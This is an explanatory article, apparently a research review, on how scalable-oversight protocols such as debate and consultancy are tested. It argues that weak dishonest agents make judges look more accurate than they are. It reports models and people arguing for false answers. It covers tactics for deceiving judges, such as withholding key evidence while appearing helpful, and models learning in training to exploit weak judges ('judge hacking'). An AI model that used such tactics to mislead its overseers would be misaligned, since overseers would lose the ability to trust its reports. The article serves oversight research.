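# Weak dishonest agents in tests of AI oversight protocols

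## How are oversight protocols tested, and who plays the dishonest side?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, in which AI agents present arguments and a less informed judge (a person or a weaker model) reaches a verdict. To test a protocol, experimenters usually have a person or a model argue for an answer they know to be wrong, and count how often the judge accepts it. The outcome depends partly on how well this dishonest agent argues. In several published experiments the agent argued poorly, which can make the judge look better than it would against a capable liar.

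The problem arises because much of AI training relies on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that would rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that this method rewards answers that merely sound true if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. In a workshop talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman gave the example of asking a model for candidate drug molecules against a new disease. The model might combine more knowledge than any person could, but its suggestions would be of little use if nobody had grounds to trust them.

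### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed one remedy in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In their example, the agents debate where the judge should go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything that bears on the choice, because if both agents are strong, the line of argument they pick is evidence about all the lines they could have picked.

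The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors left this claim to be tested by experiment. They hoped that, if it was true, agents trained by playing against copies of themselves would end up telling the truth, because lying would lose them the game.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent, and Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. A single agent, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions and then decides. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge does not know when. The design imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which one person also faces one unreliable expert, except that a consultant with the wrong answer misleads on purpose. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an ordinary user deciding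 whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

In the version that Michael and colleagues ran with people in every role, the judge first reads the question and the two candidate answers and gives a probability for each. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. In each round that follows, the judge speaks first, then debater A, then debater B. At each turn the judge revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either continues, which slightly lowers the judge's own score, or stops and makes the latest probabilities the verdict. The judge sees a round's speeches only after both debaters have submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was lying. Consultancy follows the same pattern with one speaker, who gets twice the space so that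 the judge can receive as much text per round as in debate.

Tests with language models tend to be more rigid. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, with up to 150 words each, and a consultant gets 300. The judge in a plain debate only reads the finished transcript, while the judge in an interactive variant can comment between rounds. Each model has a scratchpad for its reasoning that the other players cannot see. The experimenters ran every consultancy twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

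### A story the judge cannot read

An experiment needs questions that the experimenters can grade but the judge cannot answer alone. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the usual approach, called sandwiching, in which a non-expert judge works with an AI system under a protocol, and researchers check whether the judge reaches an expert's accuracy. Success would be some evidence that an expert using the same protocol could get reliable answers to questions the expert could not answer alone.

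Testers can create the gap between agent and judge artificially. When Irving and colleagues wrote, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so they suggested using information asymmetry, which means giving the agents information that the judge lacks. An agent that knows more then stands in for one that thinks better. In their own small trial, two programs see an image of a handwritten digit. One claims the true label and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which never sees the whole image. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time; after a six-pixel debate, the true label won 88.9% of the time. The liar was strong because, for each image, a computer search with full access to the judge tried all nine false labels, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. A search can't be this exhaustive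 when agents argue in English, because there are too many possible lies.

Many experimenters use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, for debates in English. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Other workers then had 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword, and a third group answered with no time limit. About half of the questions form a hard subset, which most of the workers with 45 seconds got wrong. New readers with no time limit, voting in groups of three, answered 89.1% of a sample of these hard questions correctly.

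The debate experiments mostly use hard questions about science-fiction stories. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

The wrong answers also come from QuALITY. The untimed readers marked the most tempting of the three wrong options as the "best distractor", and the debate experimenters keep only that option and the right answer. With an implausible wrong answer, the honest side could win for that reason alone. Khan and colleagues also noticed that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, but did so less with the best distractor, because the story was ambiguous enough to support a case for it.

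Verified quotes are the judge's only reliable evidence about the story. In the human experiments, a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the interface highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Khan and colleagues used software to check each quotation against the text and tag it as verified or unverified, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Without such a check, they noted, a dishonest agent could make up a different story in which its answer is correct. When they removed quotations, judge accuracy fell under both protocols. Verification shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, and the agent still chooses which passages to quote and how to interpret them.

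Researchers then count how often the judge picks the right answer. Guessing gives 50%. Khan and colleagues set a floor and a ceiling for their language-model judges. A judge given only the question was right 48% of the time, and one also given the story was right 92.5% of the time.

### One question under both protocols

In an invented story about the crew of a stranded survey ship, the captain, Ilse, switches off the distress beacon, and the question is why. The right answer is that she wants to keep rescuers away from an infection on board, and the best distractor is that she wants to save power for the heating. Early in the story the engineer reports that the batteries have eleven hours left and the cabin is freezing. Much later Ilse watches the rescue ship go by and says, "Let them pass. What Tam has stops with us."

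In a debate, the agent with the heating answer opens by quoting the engineer's report, and its opponent opens by quoting Ilse's remark. The judge now has two genuine quotations that support different answers. In the next round, the dishonest debater has to explain away Ilse's words. It might claim that Tam has a stolen map of an ore field and that the captain wants to keep it from rivals. The honest debater answers with a verified sentence about the sores on Tam's neck and challenges its opponent to quote a line that mentions a map. No such line exists, and the judge, who has read perhaps four sentences of the story, chooses the infection.

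When a consultant argues for the heating answer, nobody will quote Ilse unless the consultant does. The consultant presents the engineer's report, adds a line about ice on the cabin wall, and argues that the beacon was the largest drain on the batteries. If the judge asks whether the captain gave any reason for letting the rescuers go by, a skilled consultant replies with a true, harmless sentence about her looking tired and doesn't mention Tam. The judge cannot tell whether the consultant is holding anything back. Khan and colleagues found that this was by far the most common reason their human judges went wrong in consultancies.

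### Where the liar comes from

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, both agents choose what to argue for and may choose the same thing, so neither is rewarded specifically for defending a falsehood. In their experiments, however, they assigned one player to lie in advance. They reasoned that people in particular may be inclined to tell the truth, and that two honest players would leave nothing to measure. They also set a demanding standard for success, that the honest player must beat *any* liar. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest.

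Researchers also want to know how a protocol would hold up against a future system that deceives well, and they have only people and current models to stand in for it. Michael and colleagues recruited members of New York University's debate team, explicitly as a proxy for powerful AI. An audience member asked Bowman why the method did not look more like peer review, where authors believe what they claim. He answered that nobody should take a model's motives for granted, and that a better comparison was a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

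Most experiments use assigned dishonesty, where the experimenter tells the agent which answer to defend. The assignment doesn't depend on how hard the question is, so difficulty doesn't skew the results, but the agent may not argue its side with conviction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defend true and false statements about little-known technologies, and collected 507 verdicts from people. They required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side's broader position, because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge and present the same content in different words.

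An agent may also defend a wrong answer because it would give that answer anyway. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied such errors through open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer, and open debate, in which one debater does so and the other takes the opposite side. They reused the assigned sessions, keeping those where the assignment matched what the model, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, had answered when asked directly. The model's own choice was wrong on 12% of questions with a hidden source text, 16% of text questions without one, and 29% of questions with images. These mistakes are closer than staged lies to what users encounter. However, they probably fall on harder questions than average, and studying them tests whether a judge notices an error, not whether it notices concealment.

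Some later work favours this design. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study with human participants, uses open consultancy and cites criticism of assigned consultancy as a benchmark. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a stronger model supplies the answer and a critic may challenge it, so that consultancy does not suffer from "forced false advocacy". The objection is fair, because a protocol whose only speaker lies half of the time is easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded about their own comparison. Forcing the consultant to lie so often makes consultancy look worse than it would be in use, while the concern about weak liars is that their clumsy lies make it look better.

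Training can also make an agent dishonest without anyone instructing it to be. If an agent's reward depends on what the judge believes, training favours whatever persuades the judge, true or false. In the scheme that Bowman described, a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small reward and B's a small penalty, whichever answer is right. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a failure known as judge hacking. Such an agent has practised finding out what its judge will believe, unlike a model that is merely instructed to defend the wrong answer.

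A judge that catches a poor liar has therefore not shown that it can catch a good one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gave this warning soon after the method was introduced. Researchers who picked debaters at random, it said, might conclude that honesty wins, when more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Using subject experts may not help, since they may only have experience of trying to tell the truth. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their own debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily, and that this might explain part of the judges' success. The judges' scores don't show how skilled the liar was. If the consultant in the story of the beacon is asked about the captain's reasons and readily quotes her remark about Tam, the judge picks the infection and gets the same score as a judge who got the truth out of a skilled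 liar.

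## How does a weak dishonest agent change the measured result?

In consultancy, the consultant lies in half of the sessions, so judge accuracy is the average of how often the judge believes an honest consultant and how often the judge rejects a dishonest one. Suppose these rates are 90% and 60%, which gives an accuracy of 75%. If a worse liar replaces the consultant and the judge catches its lies 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the judge is no more skilled. A consultant that always convinces the judge, right or wrong, produces rates of 100% and 0%, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

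Average accuracy doesn't show whether judges did better with honest or dishonest consultants, but Michael and colleagues reported the two separately. When the consultant was OpenAI's GPT-4, judges were right 74% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. The researchers suggest that a badly executed lie reveals the model's dishonesty, whereas judges may always have some doubt about an honest consultant. Overall accuracy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with human consultants, who deceived the judge in 40% of their dishonest sessions. If GPT-4 had lied as successfully as the humans did, its overall figure would have been 67%.

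### When the liar concedes

A dishonest debater may also give up, for instance by admitting that the story supports its opponent. Let c be the share of debates in which this happens, and a the judge's accuracy in the rest. If the judge always recognises a concession, then

accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If, for illustration, the dishonest debater concedes in 30% of debates (c = 0.3) and the judge is right in 65% of the others (a = 0.65), measured accuracy is 0.3 + 0.455, or 75.5%. That is more than ten points above the judge's accuracy in the debates it had to decide. In consultancy, concessions affect only the half of sessions in which the consultant is dishonest. If the judge catches a dishonest consultant 60% of the time, and that consultant starts conceding in 30% of its sessions, the judge's success against it rises to 72% and overall accuracy rises from 75% to 81%.

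Experimenters who count concessions can calculate a, the judge's accuracy in the contested debates. If the reported accuracy is 80%, a is about 78% when the liar conceded one debate in ten, but only 60% when it conceded half of them. The correction is imperfect because a model probably concedes most often where the wrong answer is hardest to defend. The contested debates are then harder than average for the judge, so a may understate the judge's accuracy against a liar that never conceded.

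Small changes in prompt wording can alter c. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of their consultant prompt, the consultant conceded on an extra 3% of questions. With the illustrative rates above, that would add only about half a point to consultancy accuracy, but the danger grows if experimenters tune their prompts for accuracy, because they could end up choosing whichever prompt makes the liar concede most often. A debater that always conceded the wrong side would give the judge 100% accuracy, but the protocol would still be useless on a question where the model did not know which side was wrong. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning debaters to win from both sides, since a debater that concedes loses those debates.

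### A rating for each side

The score they recommend for this purpose is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Khan and colleagues had different models debate one another, then found the ratings that best reproduced the observed win rates. Equal ratings predict an even split, and a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at zero.

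A single rating mixes a model's skill at defending right answers with its skill at defending wrong ones. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each model a correct rating, for debates in which it has the right answer, and an incorrect rating, for debates in which it has the wrong one. In self-play, the honest copy brings the correct rating and the dishonest copy brings the incorrect rating. If G is the correct rating minus the incorrect rating, the formula becomes a prediction of judge accuracy:

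accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400))

A gap of zero predicts 50%, a gap of 100 predicts 64%, and a gap of 200 predicts 76%.

The same gap between correct and incorrect ratings can arise in different ways. A model with a correct rating of 150 and an incorrect rating of 50 has a gap of 100. The gap grows to 200 if its developers improve its honest arguments until the correct rating reaches 250, or if they make it a worse liar so that the incorrect rating drops to −50. Predicted accuracy rises from 64% to 76% either way, but in the second case it rises only because the model argues less well for incorrect answers.

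Publishing both ratings would distinguish these two cases, but it would not explain why an incorrect rating is low. The wrong answers may be hard for any debater to defend, or the model may be bad at defending them. To find out, experimenters need to test a better liar on the same questions with the same judge. If the better liar wins much more often, the first one lacked skill. If a variety of capable liars all do badly, the truth is probably easier to argue. Khan and colleagues interpreted the gaps they measured as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying. They also acknowledged that training had made their models inclined to be honest, and that debate might not suit deceptive models.

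The gap is also harder to interpret because models make mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater arguing for the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and may then argue as effectively as its opponent. A small gap can therefore come from either a mistaken model or one that lies skillfully.

Some ratings combine the two sides of a debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the same 400-point formula to give language models one rating as debaters and another as judges. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions from people and models, the judge rating rose with a model's general ability while the debater rating stayed flat. The researchers expected the flat debater rating because both debaters in a match become stronger together,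 and they considered the result promising for oversight. But the rating would also stay flat if neither side became more persuasive, so the result cannot establish that judges withstood better lies.

### Which way the error runs

Consultancy accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between how often the judge believes an honest consultant and how often the judge believes a dishonest one. Debate accuracy depends on the gap between the two debaters' ratings. A model that is equally unpersuasive on both sides may therefore distort neither result. If the model is weaker on one side, the measured accuracy is wrong in a direction that depends on which side is weaker.

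A weak dishonest agent raises the judge's measured accuracy in both protocols, but probably more in consultancy. This is because a debate opponent would have exposed many of the lies anyway, while a judge in consultancy often has only the liar's own mistakes to go on. Suppose judges facing skilled liars are 75% accurate in consultancy and 85% accurate in debate. With clumsy liars, both figures might rise to 90%, and debate's ten-point advantage would disappear.

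Michael and colleagues may have seen something like this. When people played the experts, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. An experimenter who tested only GPT-4 could have concluded that adding an opponent doesn't help judges. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or debating, or that they hadn't worked hard enough on its prompt.

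Weak honest arguments lower debate accuracy. When GPT-4 debated, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found that the honest side used evidence poorly in 67% of their judges' debate errors. Since those judges erred in 12% of debates, better use of evidence by the honest side could have raised accuracy by up to about eight percentage points, if the dishonest side had stayed the same.

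Khan and colleagues also ran tests with human judges using versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 that were rated lower than their best debater, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo. As consultants, both models were less persuasive, and judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants. Debate accuracy was also lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. The questions differed between experiments, which may account for some of the drop. But a test with weak models can make debate look worse than a test with strong ones would, so experimenters can't correct for weak agents by subtracting a few points from every result.

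A liar's strength also depends on the protocol. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) compared protocols by how convincing an expert could be for the right answer and for the wrong one. A commenter objected that this is not a fixed property of the expert. Someone could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one argument might accept it. In a debate, the judge can accept only one of the two, and each side can attack the other's argument. A model that lies well enough for consultancy may therefore be a weak liar in debate.

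### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that protocols should be evaluated by the behaviour they reward rather than by judge accuracy. Their main example is an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore have a judge accuracy of over 90%, although it involves no oversight.

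Kenton and colleagues found that when consultants chose their own answers, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. If a consultant chooses correctly 88% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are correct, the judge will be right about 80% of the time without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. For a similar reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* replaces accuracy with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and gives both scores equal weight. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

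A judge's prior knowledge can also raise accuracy. When Carro and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge, it was right 84.85% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% of the time afterward, so only 5.55 percentage points of its final accuracy were gained over the dishonest side during the debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also reject the usual comparisons. They argue that debate can easily beat a judge with no help, because that judge has less information than a debate judge, and they agree that assigned consultancy is too easy to beat.

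The proposed alternative is the agent score difference. Experimenters run the protocol once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability the judge gives the agent's answer. The score is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus the natural logarithm of the second. If the judge gives the truthful agent's answer 0.8 and the lying agent's answer 0.6, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. A positive score means that an agent seeking the judge's agreement does better by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both agents completely.

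In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy the experimenters score. The two probabilities therefore add up to exactly 1, and the agent score difference is another measure of how strongly the judge favours the right answer. A weak liar then has the same effect on the score difference as on accuracy.

The metric doesn't remove the problem in consultancy either, because one of its two terms depends on the lying agent. In the table's example, the judge always gives an honest consultant's answer a probability of 0.9, and only the liar's skill changes. The second column shows the probability the judge gives to the right answer, averaged over honest and dishonest sessions.

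| Judge's belief in the liar | Average belief in the right answer | Agent score difference (logarithmic) | Agent score difference (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Concessions affect the logarithmic version of the agent score difference especially badly. In the earlier example, the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.6, which gives an average difference of 0.29. If the liar concedes in 30% of its sessions, and the judge then gives its answer a probability of 0.01, the average difference rises to about 1.52. If the judge gave the conceded answers a probability of zero, the difference would be infinite.

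To avoid infinities, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculate their results with the Brier score, which measures squared distance from the truth. Their formula simplifies to twice the judge's belief in the truthful agent minus twice the judge's belief in the lying one. This rescales the balanced average in the second column, so each extra percentage point of average belief in the right answer adds 0.04 to the score. The two measures therefore rank protocols in the same order, and a weak liar raises both.

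The choice of scale can also change the apparent trend. Suppose that better arguments raise acceptance of honest consultants from 90% to 95% and acceptance of liars from 40% to 50%. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 45, and accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%. But the odds of acceptance rise from 9 to 19 for honest consultants and from about 0.67 to 1 for liars, so the ratio of the two odds grows from 13.5 to 19. Roger considers the logarithm of the odds the natural scale for rewarding convincing arguments. Elo ratings also use a log-odds scale, so a widening gap in debate ratings and a narrowing gap in consultancy percentages do not necessarily conflict.

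Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their metric on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had calculators. On the Brier scale, which runs from −2 to 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. A judge with no help scored about 1.23, as did a judge who read one argument and could not ask questions. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers attributed the low scores to the judge's conversation with the consultant, which seemed to make GPT-4o-mini easier to manipulate.

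Consultancy may also have scored badly partly because its liars had clearer permission to lie. Debaters and writers of single arguments were told to make the best possible case and to give a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

All of these agents lied because they were prompted to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". To anticipate results for more capable models, they propose plotting the agent score difference against each agent's average success. But that average includes honest arguments, so a model can score higher by defending the truth better while lying as badly as before. The plot would then show honest agents gaining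 an advantage as models improve, even though no better liar had been tested.

Roger's version of open consultancy rewards the agent during training for convincing the judge, so it doesn't rely on a prompted lie. The agent will settle on the truth only if its best case for the right answer is more convincing than its best case for the wrong one. A model told to lie produces just one attempt at arguing for the wrong answer, which may be much less convincing than the best case it would learn to make through training.

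## How well did human debaters and consultants deceive judges?

Skilled people were much better than GPT-4 at deceiving judges in consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where people judged every session, human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of their dishonest sessions and GPT-4 did so in 13%.

### A leaderboard for liars

The researchers recruited 19 New York University employees to debate, consult and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and three of them had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument.

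Everyone received a score after each session. If a judge ends with probability p on the right answer, having chosen t times to continue, then

judge's score = log₂ p − 0.05t

A debater's score is log₂ of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer. A judge who stops immediately, with 50% on each answer, scores −1. If a liar persuades the judge that the right answer has only a 10% probability, the judge scores −3.3 or worse and the liar scores −0.15. The researchers kept separate leaderboards for judging, defending right answers and defending wrong answers, and asked participants to raise their average on each, so nobody could make up for poor lying by being persuasive when honest.

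They collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. For consultancy, the table's fourth column counts only sessions with a dishonest consultant.

| Experts and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Dishonest side won | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 16% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
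| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 40% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 22% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 13% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

If half of the human consultancies were dishonest, judges must have believed honest human consultants about 88% of the time. They believed GPT-4 74% of the time when it was honest. GPT-4 was therefore less convincing than people by 14 percentage points when telling the truth and by 27 points when lying.

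The samples are small. On the same assumption, about 19 of 48 lies by human consultants succeeded, compared with about 5 of 38 by GPT-4. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but the human consultants' underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 54%.

Dishonest GPT-4 debaters won slightly more often than dishonest human debaters, although they quoted far less of the story. But their opponents were also GPT-4 and quoted just as little. Consultancy is a better measure than debate of how well someone lies, because a consultant has no opponent.

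Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident judges were when they were wrong. In human consultancy, judges scored an average of −1.24, so they would have done better to stop immediately and report 50%. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of that loss. Most of the rest comes from judges who put high probabilities on wrong answers, which lowers a logarithmic score sharply. Judges gained about 0.01 bits of information per round from human consultants and 0.09 from human debaters. One bit would take a judge from 50% to certainty.

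### The invoice in the stolen car

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of the same question under different conditions, chosen because the contrast was instructive. In the story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov pockets an invoice in the Cubans' room and later leaves it in a stolen car so that the authorities will blame the Cubans.

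The human consultant had to defend the wrong answer and had one excellent quotation for it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant repeatedly returned to this line, surrounded it with long plot summaries, and linked it to the real alliance between Cuba and the Soviet Union.

The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest consultant would cite in favour of the other answer. The consultant replied that the Cubans are arrested near the end, began to quote the passage, and said there was no room left to finish it. The consultant added that the scapegoat answer would be hard to argue for, and didn't mention the invoice in the car. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After eleven speeches from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked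 that some evidence might still be hidden.

In the human debate, the dishonest debater used the same quotation, and after the opening statements the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops the invoice on the front seat of the car. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

GPT-4 defended the wrong answer much less carefully. When the judge asked both debaters to summarise the story, the dishonest copy quoted the discovery of the invoice and wrote that Pashkov had framed the Cubans. It then claimed that this added to the Americans' trouble. The human consultant had withheld this evidence, the strongest against the wrong answer, for eleven turns.

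### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the roughly 25 mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the dishonest side played to a false intuition the judge already held.

Dishonest debaters also exploited false intuitions, in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong. But many of the other causes of error were failings of the judge or the honest debater, so a dishonest debater could win without lying especially well. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of these debates and stopped after a single round in 25%. In 21%, a debater did not respond to the other side's arguments.

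Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled experts should make consultancy less accurate and debate more accurate, because better consultants would hide evidence more effectively and better honest debaters would stop overlooking it. They acknowledged that dishonest debaters would also improve, so the prediction for debate needs testing. The error analysis can't test it because it covers only the lies that worked. It doesn't show how close the failed lies came to working, or what the liars could have done differently.

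The participants got some practice at improving their lies in regular feedback sessions, where they reviewed the debates and consultancies that had gone wrong and shared advice. They suggested that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence on the other side can say that the story contains none. It may work better to appear helpful, especially with a suspicious judge, as the consultant in "The Cool War" did.

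Judges learned countermeasures in the same meetings. They could present the consultant with their own version of the opposing argument, ask for more of the text around a quotation, or request passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. GPT-4 was easier to catch, because asking it to summarize the whole story or comment on the other answer often revealed that it was lying. Judges also treated a shortage of quotations, or quotations that didn't match the argument, as a sign of lying. Their 87% accuracy against dishonest GPT-4 consultants was therefore partly due to their having learned the habits of that particular model.

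### What else changed between conditions

People and GPT-4 differed in more than skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it less prone to lying. Its prompt ruled out conceding, but also required evidence and logical reasoning for everything it argued, and included no advice on misleading a judge. The human consultants could discuss their failed lies with colleagues and try something else next time.

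The researchers also started the formats at different times, adding consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July after months of human debates. The mix of participants shifted as people's availability changed. Judges and consultants in the later sessions had plenty of experience with debate but were still learning the new formats. The human consultants might have deceived more judges if they had practiced consultancy as much as debate.

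The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's skill, to check whether a different mix of judges explained the results. Judges were still more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0487, compared with 0.04 in the simpler test). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the GPT-4 sessions and the human ones. The conclusion that more skilled debaters improve debate while more skilled consultants harm consultancy is therefore based on two levels of skill, GPT-4 and human, and on differences that could be due to chance. The evidence that people were better liars than GPT-4 is stronger, because the gap in the dishonest consultancies was much larger.

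### Lies that nobody tried

Human consultants failed to deceive the judge in 60% of their dishonest sessions. Deceiving a judge is easier in consultancy than in debate, but it is still hard because a persistent judge can prolong the session and keep asking for evidence. The consultant has to keep a false account consistent with every passage the judge requests.

Michael and colleagues wanted to approximate an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy. An experiment can't reach that point if the liars miss strong strategies, and the researchers acknowledged that theirs may have missed some. Reading the transcripts can't rule this out, because a reader would have to think of a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have exposed it. The researchers thought finding such strategies would take much stronger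 pressure on debaters to win, which might become practical only once AI systems could debate well.

The scoring formula may have discouraged bold lies. Suppose a dishonest debater's lie is equally likely to leave the judge 90% or 1% convinced. The debater would average about −3.4. A cautious argument that always leaves the judge 20% convinced scores about −2.3, although it never wins. Someone trying to climb the leaderboard should choose the cautious argument. Nothing shows that the students reasoned this way, but the formula didn't reward them simply for deceiving as many judges as possible.

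Two earlier studies at the same university rewarded writers directly for winning. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelancers to write one argument each for right or wrong answers to QuALITY questions, and paid them a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. Judges could also look at the story for 90 seconds. They were most accurate when they saw the writers' selected passages without the arguments, and adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

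*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Writers defending the right answer received 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while those defending a wrong answer received 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained. Judges still did no better with the arguments than without them. When the researchers only weakly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, 72.2% of answers were correct with both rounds of argument and 74.8% without.

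Raters in the second study also judged whether the lies could have been better. They read four of the stories and scored each argument from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a more convincing one for the same answer. Opening arguments for wrong answers averaged 7.2 and rebuttals 7.1, compared with 7.5 and 7.9 for right answers. By this measure, the liars did nearly as well as the honest writers. But raters could only compare a lie with alternatives they had thought of, so this method would miss a better strategy that none of them imagined.

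These null results are compatible with the later success of debate. Judges who can skim the story depend less on the debaters than judges who see only quotations do, and debaters limited to one or two fixed turns have little opportunity to expose a lie.

### Are skilled people still a good stand-in?

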